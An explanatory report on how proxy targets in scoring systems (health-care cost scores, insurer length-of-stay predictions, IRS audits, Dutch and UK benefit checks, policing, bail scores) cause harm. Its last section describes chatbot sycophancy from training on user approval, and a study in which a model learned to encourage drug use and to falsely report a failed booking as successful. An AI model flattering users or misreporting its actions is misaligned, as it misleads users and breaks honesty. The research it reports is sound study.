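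The industry also judged such algorithms by how well they predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries did so when it evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one. Removing race from the inputs did not prevent the problem either, because a history of low spending carries much of the same information. The researchers found the problem only by using a separate measure of health from medical records and laboratory tests.

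### What happened when the target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target each time. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
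| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. Everything else about the models stayed the same, so this is direct evidence of the proxy's effect. The patients selected by illness accounted for less of the total spending, which matters if the hospital mainly wants to save money. But when the programmes save money, they do so by preventing emergencies, and they increase some routine costs. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget would therefore have had good reason to predict avoidable cost instead of total cost, which also selected more Black patients.

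Predicting illness is also imperfect, because the programme should ideally go to the people it would help most, who are not necessarily the sickest. A count of illnesses is still a proxy for benefit, though a closer one than total spending. To measure benefit directly, a hospital would have to offer places to some patients at random and compare their outcomes with those of patients who were not offered places.

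After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the vendor, which repeated the work on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. In that dataset, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then trained the model to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The model did not use race as an input, and the training method was otherwise unchanged.

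### How much harm the score did

The study measured who would be selected for the programme but did not track deaths or worsening health. It cites other research in which differences in blood pressure and blood sugar as large as those it found were associated with differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively. These percentages indicate how much sicker the Black patients were and are not estimates of deaths caused by missing a place in the programme.

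The number of people who lost out is also uncertain, but the hospital's figures allow a rough estimate. The programme enrolled 1.3% of about 100,000 patient-years (one patient observed for one year), or about 1,300 places over the three years. Black patients had 19.2% of these places, and would have had 29.2% if the hospital had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health. About 130 places would then have gone to Black patients instead of others. Similar errors across the country could have affected a great many people, but the industry's estimate of 200 million includes everyone who received a score, whether or not it harmed them.

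Doctors did little to correct the bias. The group they chose was 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors made up for a small part of the bias, although their statistical test found no significant difference between the two figures. The doctors were working from lists based on the score, so the result does not show how well they would have chosen without it.

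The score helped Black patients compared with a lottery, since they made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. This is what one would expect from a poor proxy that is still related to its goal. The complaint against the score is that a much better target was available in the same records at little extra expense.

### What has changed since 2019

The paper did not name the product, but journalists soon identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. New York regulators asked the company to show that the product did not discriminate. Optum replied that the cost model was one of many elements meant to guide how patients were chosen. The researchers and Optum had planned to use a better target in a later version, but the 84% reduction came from a test on stored data and does not show what hospitals later used.

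Vendors rarely disclose what their scores are built to predict, so it is hard to say how many still predict cost. Some scores should predict cost. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, uses predicted spending to adjust its payments to private insurers, and spending is what it needs to estimate. The same score is a poor proxy when a hospital uses it to decide which patients need a nurse.

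A federal rule issued in 2024 partly addresses the problem. From May 2025, it requires hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. But this duty depends on a tool's inputs, and the cost score went wrong because of what it predicted. An auditor would have had to examine the score because it used age and sex, but could still have passed it after finding that it ignored race and predicted cost accurately.

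### Insurers' predictions of how long patients need care

Tools that predict how long a patient will need care raise a similar question. The best known is nH Predict, developed by naviHealth, another UnitedHealth subsidiary. It compares a patient who has left hospital for a nursing facility with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long the stay will last. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026), Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, puts the number of past patients at about six million.

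The length of past stays could be as misleading as past costs. If some earlier patients went home because their insurer stopped paying, a model that learned from their stays would underestimate how long people need to stay. This flaw is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it in nH Predict.

The lawsuit over nH Predict began in November 2023. Its lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Some plaintiffs spent up to $70,000 of their own money, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to decide when to end coverage, and that some patients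 deteriorated or died as a result.

UnitedHealth agrees that its staff use nH Predict but denies that the tool decides coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) explains that care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, use the predictions to plan for a patient's discharge. Coordinators can approve care, but only doctors can refuse it, and the company maintains that doctors do so without relying on the tool. However, coordinators also use the tool to help set when they review whether a patient still needs care. An early predicted discharge could therefore lead to an early review, and so an earlier chance to end coverage, even if the doctor never saw the prediction. The company says coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement.

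The most damaging allegation is that staff were given a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. The health news site STAT reported this from internal documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. If this is true, matching the forecast became a proxy objective for the staff themselves. The goal would also have made the tool look accurate, because stays would have ended close to the predicted day whatever the patient needed.

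The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" is much weaker. It comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90% of denials were overturned when patients appealed. Only about 0.2% of patients did appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and we would know nothing about the other 9,980. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and a denial can be reversed without a finding of error. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2024) notes that one of the original plaintiffs obtained his benefits through a decision both sides had agreed to. Reversal rates are also high across private Medicare plans as a whole. Potter reports that these plans refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, and that more than 80% of the refusals patients challenged were overturned.

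A Senate investigation provides better evidence. It found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). The increase makes it more likely that the new arrangements led to denials, but it doesn't show whether the cause was the predictions or something else that changed when naviHealth took over the reviews.

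No court has yet decided whether the main allegations are true. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims because federal law overrides them. It let two contract claims proceed, taking the plaintiffs' account as true only for the purpose of that ruling. The remaining dispute is whether UnitedHealth broke a written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for asking the court to treat the case as a class action, and December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. Both dates may slip, since the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) invited proposals in September to extend the timetable. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit, and Cigna faces one over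 a different system.

Even a victory for the plaintiffs might reveal little about the proxy. A company could break its promise by relying on an accurate tool, or keep it while its doctors made poor decisions unaided. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) lists the amount that members overpaid for their insurance as one measure of damages, which could be calculated without counting the patients whose health suffered. The court has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, but not the tool's data, rules or source code. Without the data, the plaintiffs cannot retrain the model on a different target and see who would have been treated differently, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the model they studied.

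## Risk scores in welfare, tax and policing

Governments use risk scores to decide whom to audit, investigate or detain. In some cases, as with the cost-based score in health care, researchers have shown that a different target would have changed who bore the burden. In others, most of the harm came from harsh rules or careless administration, and a better target would have made little difference.

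The academic paper behind Narayanan and Kapoor's review of predictive systems is *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). These are four of the eight tools that it examines closely:

| Tool | Construct | Target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, used by US courts | Danger or flight risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Whether to release a defendant, and on what bail |
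| Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used by a Pennsylvania county | Child maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or several referrals, within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| Upstart, a lending platform | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone assessed the user as high-risk | Whether to request a welfare check |

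Several of these targets partly record what officials or reviewers did. Suppose 30 of every 100 people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime, but police catch two thirds of the offenders in one neighbourhood and one third in the other. The re-arrest rates are 20% and 10%. A model that predicts re-arrest perfectly will give people in the first neighbourhood risk scores twice as high on average, although people in both neighbourhoods reoffend at the same rate. Wang and colleagues expect re-arrest to be biased against Black people for this reason.

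The paper identifies seven flaws that developers cannot easily remove by redesigning a tool:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The target differs from the construct.
- The training data come from different people or circumstances.
- Individual futures are hard to predict.
- Performance differs between groups.
- People have little chance to challenge a decision.
- People change their behaviour to suit the score, as Goodhart's law suggests.

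Poor targets and strategic behaviour are problems with the proxy, but a tool with an ideal target can still fail in the other ways. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, another pre-trial tool, built it from 1.5 million cases in 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its thresholds led courts to detain too many people. Wang and colleagues had only partial or circumstantial evidence for some combinations of tool and flaw.

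### Tax audits in the United States

Better evidence on targets comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year. The team included researchers from Stanford University, the Treasury and the IRS. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

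Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and moderate incomes. Software chose most of these audits without using race. To find out why the gap arose, the researchers needed data on errors in returns that the IRS would not normally have audited, so they used a separate set of nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. They ranked the EITC returns in this set by several objectives and calculated which ones would have been audited under each. The table gives the results for a simulated audit rate of 1.45%, the actual rate for EITC returns.

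| How the IRS selects EITC returns | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaimed credits, with perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Total unpaid tax, with perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The main IRS selection programme looked for overclaimed credits, such as a credit for a child who did not qualify. Selecting instead for total unpaid tax, which also includes tax on hidden income, reversed the gap. Credits are capped but hidden income is not, so the largest sums came from people with substantial business income who hid enough of it to appear poor enough for the EITC. These people were disproportionately not Black. Errors about dependent children were more common among Black claimants (27% against 16%). One likely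 reason is that unmarried people often cannot claim for a partner's child, even if they help support the child.

These simulations also separate the effect of the target from prediction error. The actual gap was 1.96 percentage points. With perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, more than half of it (1.08 points) would have remained. Prediction errors probably explain much of the rest, since the model that predicted overclaims produced a gap of 1.75 points. For example, the birth records that the IRS used to check claims were more likely to lack the father's details when the taxpayer was Black.

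If the IRS wanted to find as much unpaid tax as possible, overclaimed credits were a poor proxy. But federal budget officials had made these credits a priority for preventing improper payments, so selecting for them may have served the government's aims. A credit audit also costs only about $23, compared with $370 for auditing a return with substantial business income. The study's figures imply that selecting for total unpaid tax would have raised the average cost of an audit from roughly $33 to $345, and the average underpayment found from about $6,000 to $10,200, although the IRS does not always collect what it finds.

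The same figures suggest that the IRS would have audited about 110,000 fewer returns from Black EITC claimants that year if it had audited them at the same rate as others. Many of those returns contained errors, so some of the extra audits were justified. But the IRS typically withholds the refund until the audit ends, which can be hard on a poor household, and people who do not reply usually lose the credit even if they qualify for it.

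Unanswered letters also distorted the IRS's measure of success. The agency aimed for a low "no-change rate", the share of audits that produce no extra revenue. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), the IRS counted an audit as a success if the taxpayer never answered its letters. IRS officials said that Black taxpayers were less likely to answer. Because the IRS used past results to plan new audits, it risked selecting people who tended not to reply instead of people who owed tax.

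The IRS accepted the study's general findings. Its commissioner, Werfel (2023), promised Congress in a letter that there would be substantially fewer postal audits of credits, and said that the agency had changed how its scoring used information about where children live. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that the responsible division had cut new EITC audits by 53% in a year, from 183,607 to 86,521. The agency had also introduced a new scoring model and developed two machine-learning models for testing. One of these selects returns with questionable business expenses, following the Stanford finding.

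Even with fewer audits, the ratio between groups could stay the same. When TIGTA reported in May 2025, the IRS had no results on the ratio and no measurable goal for reducing it. The agency's capacity to work on its models has also shrunk. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS's research division lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, although the agency planned to use more AI.

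### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros in childcare benefit. The authority's risk model was only one part of what went wrong, although Wang and colleagues, on their project website, blame an algorithm for the accusations.

The Dutch tax authority introduced the model in 2013 and treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Amnesty's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model scored childcare benefit applications by their risk of inaccuracy. Officials then reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Inaccuracy is a poor proxy for fraud, because parents also make honest mistakes on a complicated form.

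The authority took an "all or nothing" approach to recovering money from families, so a parent who could not account for a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole benefit. In DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, objected that demanding €10,000 because of an unjustified €10 was out of all proportion and that the law had not required it. The country's highest administrative court upheld the approach until October 2019. It later apologised for taking a strict line for too long, as reported in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims* (2021).

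The model helped to determine which parents came under suspicion, but the recovery rules did most to determine how badly they suffered. The authority also found suspects without the model, for instance by investigating all the clients of particular childcare agencies. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only the money that parents could not justify, foreign nationals would still have faced unfair scrutiny, but a parent who made a €10 error would have had to repay only €10.

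Even Amnesty International, one of the model's strongest critics, describes it in *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) as a small but important part of the scandal. On the wider failure, the Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) similarly found serious and systemic shortcomings that involved all branches of government.

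### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

After the scandal, Amsterdam tried to show that a government could screen welfare applications fairly. Its model, Smart Check, picked out applications for staff to examine more closely. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in 2025.

The developers used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The first version still wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers changed how much weight each past case had in training, and the disparity shrank in tests on stored data.

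The city then tried the model on new applications for three months in 2023. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the applications that needed checking. The city ended the project later that year, after spending roughly €500,000.

Smart Check probably did little harm, because the trial was short and staff still investigated each case. Its failure suggests that removing a bias from old records does not guarantee fair results for new applicants. The choice of target may have contributed to the failure, since the training data covered only people whom staff had already chosen to investigate. But the new applicants may also have differed from earlier ones, and a sample of a few thousand is small for measuring errors in several groups. The trial does not show that a better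 target would have prevented the failure.

### Travel records and child benefit in the United Kingdom

In 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, stopped child benefit payments to thousands of parents because travel records suggested they had left the country. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) describes one family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The family never took their flight to Italy, but the authorities recorded them as having emigrated.

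The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), from the UK's public spending watchdog, describes a simple matching rule rather than machine learning. The Home Office compared benefit records with airline data and sent HMRC the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. The airline data recorded intended travel, so they could include people who had cancelled a trip. The Home Office had warned that the data could not show where someone lived without further checks.

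In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first looked for evidence of current employment in payroll records, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC dropped this check when it expanded the scheme in August 2025, because it had to use temporary staff who lacked the necessary experience. It suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. Some parents then received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC later discovered that the new matches went back five years instead of one.

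In a letter to Parliament in September, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reported that about 14,400 of the 23,700 families in completed cases were eligible for child benefit and 9,300 were not. News reports often say that HMRC wrongly stopped payments to 23,000 families, which is close to the total number of enquiries. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 families were eligible. Many people there fly home through Dublin and cross the land border, so the data showed them leaving the UK but not returning. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a lower figure of "over 8000" eligible families, which may leave out those whose payments HMRC restored automatically.

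Flight records were a poor proxy for emigration in this case, but nobody had trained a model to optimise them. The case is therefore weak evidence about harm from AI, though it does show how an agency can pursue too narrow a measure of success. HMRC's performance figures focused on errors found and money saved, and the agency could not tell the auditors how long eligible families had waited for their payments to resume. It had completed about 76% of the enquiries into eligible families by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, so some families waited for months.

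HMRC restored the payroll check when it restarted the scheme in March 2026, and gave parents a month to reply before it suspended payments. By late July, it had closed about 650 of the new cases, and almost half of those families were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first expansion. Human checks and advance notice appear to have reduced the harm, although most of the new cases were still open.

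The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most other British welfare benefits, told Parliament in October 2026 that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026, *Social Security Benefits*). The word "directly" means that this statement does not rule out models that select claims for staff to review first. The department has used such a model on applications for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Its own 2024 analysis found that the model selected people at different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality.

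### How police patrols can create their own evidence

Wang and colleagues leave predictive policing out of their review because it usually chooses places to patrol, not individuals. It still has the same problem with targets. Police want to know where crime happens, but their data cover only recorded crime, which depends partly on where officers were looking.

Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police have recorded six crimes in A and four in B. The police send out ten patrols a day, and each finds one crime wherever it goes. The table compares two ways of using the records.

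| Time | All patrols go to the district with more recorded crime: total in A and B | Patrols follow each district's share of recorded crime: total in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 |
| After one day | 16 and 4 | 12 and 8 |
| After two days | 26 and 4 | 18 and 12 |
| After three days | 36 and 4 | 24 and 16 |

Under the first rule, A's share of recorded crime rises from 60% to 90% in three days, which seems to confirm that the police were right to go there. Under the second, it stays at 60%, so the police never learn that the districts are equal. If they divided the crimes found by the number of patrols, they would get one per patrol in both districts and could correct the error. They would have to keep sending some patrols to B to make the comparison.

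Danielle Ensign and colleagues analysed this loop mathematically in 2018. They showed that even when police divide patrols among districts in proportion to recorded crime, a district with slightly more crime eventually receives nearly all of them. They proposed giving less weight to crimes that police find in places they were already likely to patrol.

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial policing product, to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. In their simulation, police would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although national survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

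Both studies show how harm could arise, but neither measured it in practice. The feedback loop is weaker for crimes such as burglary, which victims report whether or not an officer is nearby, and PredPol's makers said they did not use data on drug offences. Their randomised trial in Los Angeles found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between days when officers followed the algorithm and days when they followed human analysts. This is evidence against a large extra harm from the software, but not against bias that both methods shared, since police who rely on last year's crime map can create the same loop without software.

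### Whether a score can beat a judge

Courts have used COMPAS risk scores for years. The best-known dispute about them began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend. COMPAS had labelled 45% of the Black defendants in this group as higher risk, compared with 23% of the White defendants. The maker of COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of re-arrest for both races.

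Both claims can be true. Suppose police re-arrest 60% of the people a tool labels high-risk and 10% of those it labels low-risk, whatever their race. If the overall re-arrest rate is 40% in one group and 30% in another, the tool must label 60 of every 100 people in the first group high-risk, and 40 of every 100 in the second. Among people whom police do not re-arrest, it wrongly labels 24 of 60 high-risk in the first group (40%) and 16 of 70 in the second (23%). Changing the cut-off cannot satisfy both standards of fairness while the overall rates differ, unless prediction is perfect. Both sides of the dispute relied on recorded reoffending, so neither measured how many crimes people committed.

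Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. A simple formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.

The strongest evidence in favour of scores comes from a 2018 study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict this, so its target was close to what judges were supposed to assess. They could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so they made use of the fact that some judges were more lenient than others but received similar cases. Starting with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, they used the model to select the riskiest for detention until the release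 rate matched that of stricter judges, then compared the results.

The model could have cut missed court appearances by up to 25% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 42% without more missed appearances. It could have done either while also reducing racial disparities. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%. Human decisions are evidently a weak benchmark in some courts, and refusing to use a score can leave people in jail unnecessarily.

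These gains come from a simulation in which courts follow the model. Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly after Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score, and the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed appearances and pre-trial crime also rose slightly. Wang and colleagues argue that a decision can also change the outcome being predicted, as when high bail makes someone more likely to reoffend. A score that predicts well may therefore still lead to the wrong decision.

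### Comparing the harms

The worst documented harm was in the Netherlands, where the recovery rules contributed more to the harm than the risk score did. American tax audits probably affected more people and usually harmed each person less, but the choice of target strongly affected who was audited. HMRC's scheme, which did not use a trained model, cut off thousands of eligible families for weeks or months. For policing and bail, no one has a reliable count of the people harmed by poor targets.

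The realistic alternatives also differ. The IRS could have selected returns for total unpaid tax, at a higher cost per audit. The Dutch authority could have demanded only the money parents could not justify, and HMRC could have kept its payroll check. In court, the alternative to a score is often a judge's unaided prediction, which the New York study suggests may be worse.

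## Chatbots trained on users' approval

When chatbot users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, they supply part of the score used to train the model. Because people often like to hear that they are right, training a model to earn high ratings may encourage sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts warrant. Experiments show that sycophantic answers can distort how people judge their own behaviour. It is less clear how much sycophancy comes from training on approval, and the most serious harms are still allegations in lawsuits.

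### How ratings become a reward signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. A model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it towards answers that score highly on a combination of reward signals. These signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models (the Model Spec), and whether users like it.

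As in a ranked feed, the weight on each signal can decide which answer wins. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If w is the weight on approval, then:

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

The candid answer scores higher at w = 0.2, by 0.76 to 0.66, but the flattering one scores higher at w = 0.5, by 0.75 to 0.70. The ranking switches at w = 0.4, so a developer already near that point could tip the model towards flattery with a small adjustment.

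### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI, as well as flattering users, the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first, shorter account of the update.

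The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse. The company called this an early assessment. It did not report removing the changes one at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

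The checks before launch had mostly looked good. In A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

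The A/B tests were unlikely to find the fault because they measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on a test of approval, much as the hospital risk score did well on tests of how accurately it predicted cost.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

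OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the update went against the company's stated aims. The episode is good evidence that optimising for approval can displace other goals in a product that hundreds of millions of people use. How much harm followed is hard to judge, because the update was live for only a few days and OpenAI did not estimate how many people it affected.

### What sycophantic answers do to people

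*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. When asked for personal advice, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. When given statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they affirmed the acts 47% of the time on average.

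These rates exclude answers that took no clear side. For a typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 answers about harmful acts took a clear side, which implies that roughly one in ten of all the answers explicitly endorsed the act. However, the team found that people often read a neutral answer as approval.

Sycophancy can also be hard to notice, because the models rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic language. In one example, a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship (Stanford, 2026).

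Cheng and colleagues measured these effects in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit post whose author the community had judged to be in the wrong, then read either a sycophantic or a disapproving answer. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how far the ratings of participants who received sycophantic responses differed from those of the other participants.

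| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varying the warmth of the answer | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dilemma, varying whether the answer seemed to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

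The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, but still substantial for a single conversation. Neither a colder tone nor a label identifying the answer as AI-generated significantly reduced them. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

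People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic answers, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A company that judged the two models by ratings or repeat visits would therefore choose the one that made people less willing to apologise.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from critical answers making people more contrite than they would have been without advice. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised. In the live chats, some participants may have been right about their conflict, in which case becoming more sure that they were right did them no harm.

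In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a critical letter published in *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned whether online comments are a fair standard, because people also flatter each other in real life. Meng was also concerned that reducing sycophancy "could also diminish the perceived empathy and usability that drive adoption" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

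In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and her co-authors accepted that no single human standard is perfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and neutral outsiders. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as neutral, and judgements from paid online workers had given similar results. It is not known whether friends and relatives would flatter more or less than strangers. The experiment on warmth suggests that a chatbot can be friendly without endorsing everything its user has done, which partly addresses Meng's other concern.

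### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has looked for similar problems outside the laboratory. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that did not reflect their own values.

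About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. In these, Claude might confirm that a user was the target of a government plot or was divine. Sycophantic validation was the most common route to distorted beliefs, and outright invention was rare. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

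Although the rate is low, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In 0.048% of conversations, they also found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief. That would be 48,000 a day at the same scale, though the two groups may overlap. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. The classifier makes mistakes, and the researchers could not see what users believed before the conversation or did after it.

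Many people also turn to chatbots during a crisis. About one in 300 of the Claude conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as acute distress or danger. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users (about 1.2 million people) had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% (about 560,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A badly judged answer could therefore reach many people at a dangerous moment, though the figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because any service of that size will have many users in crisis.

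### Whether training on approval causes sycophancy

Cheng and colleagues varied the answers that people saw, not how the models were trained, so their experiments show the effects of sycophancy but not its cause. Meng overstates the evidence in a letter that credits the study with a causal link between "model alignment strategies" and human behaviour. Cheng and colleagues more cautiously suggest that optimising for immediate satisfaction has "likely already shifted" models towards appeasement.

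In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded a small open model for thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. The model's developer had already trained it to be safe, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. It also learned to claim that a travel booking had succeeded when the booking system had returned an error, because the simulated users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it.

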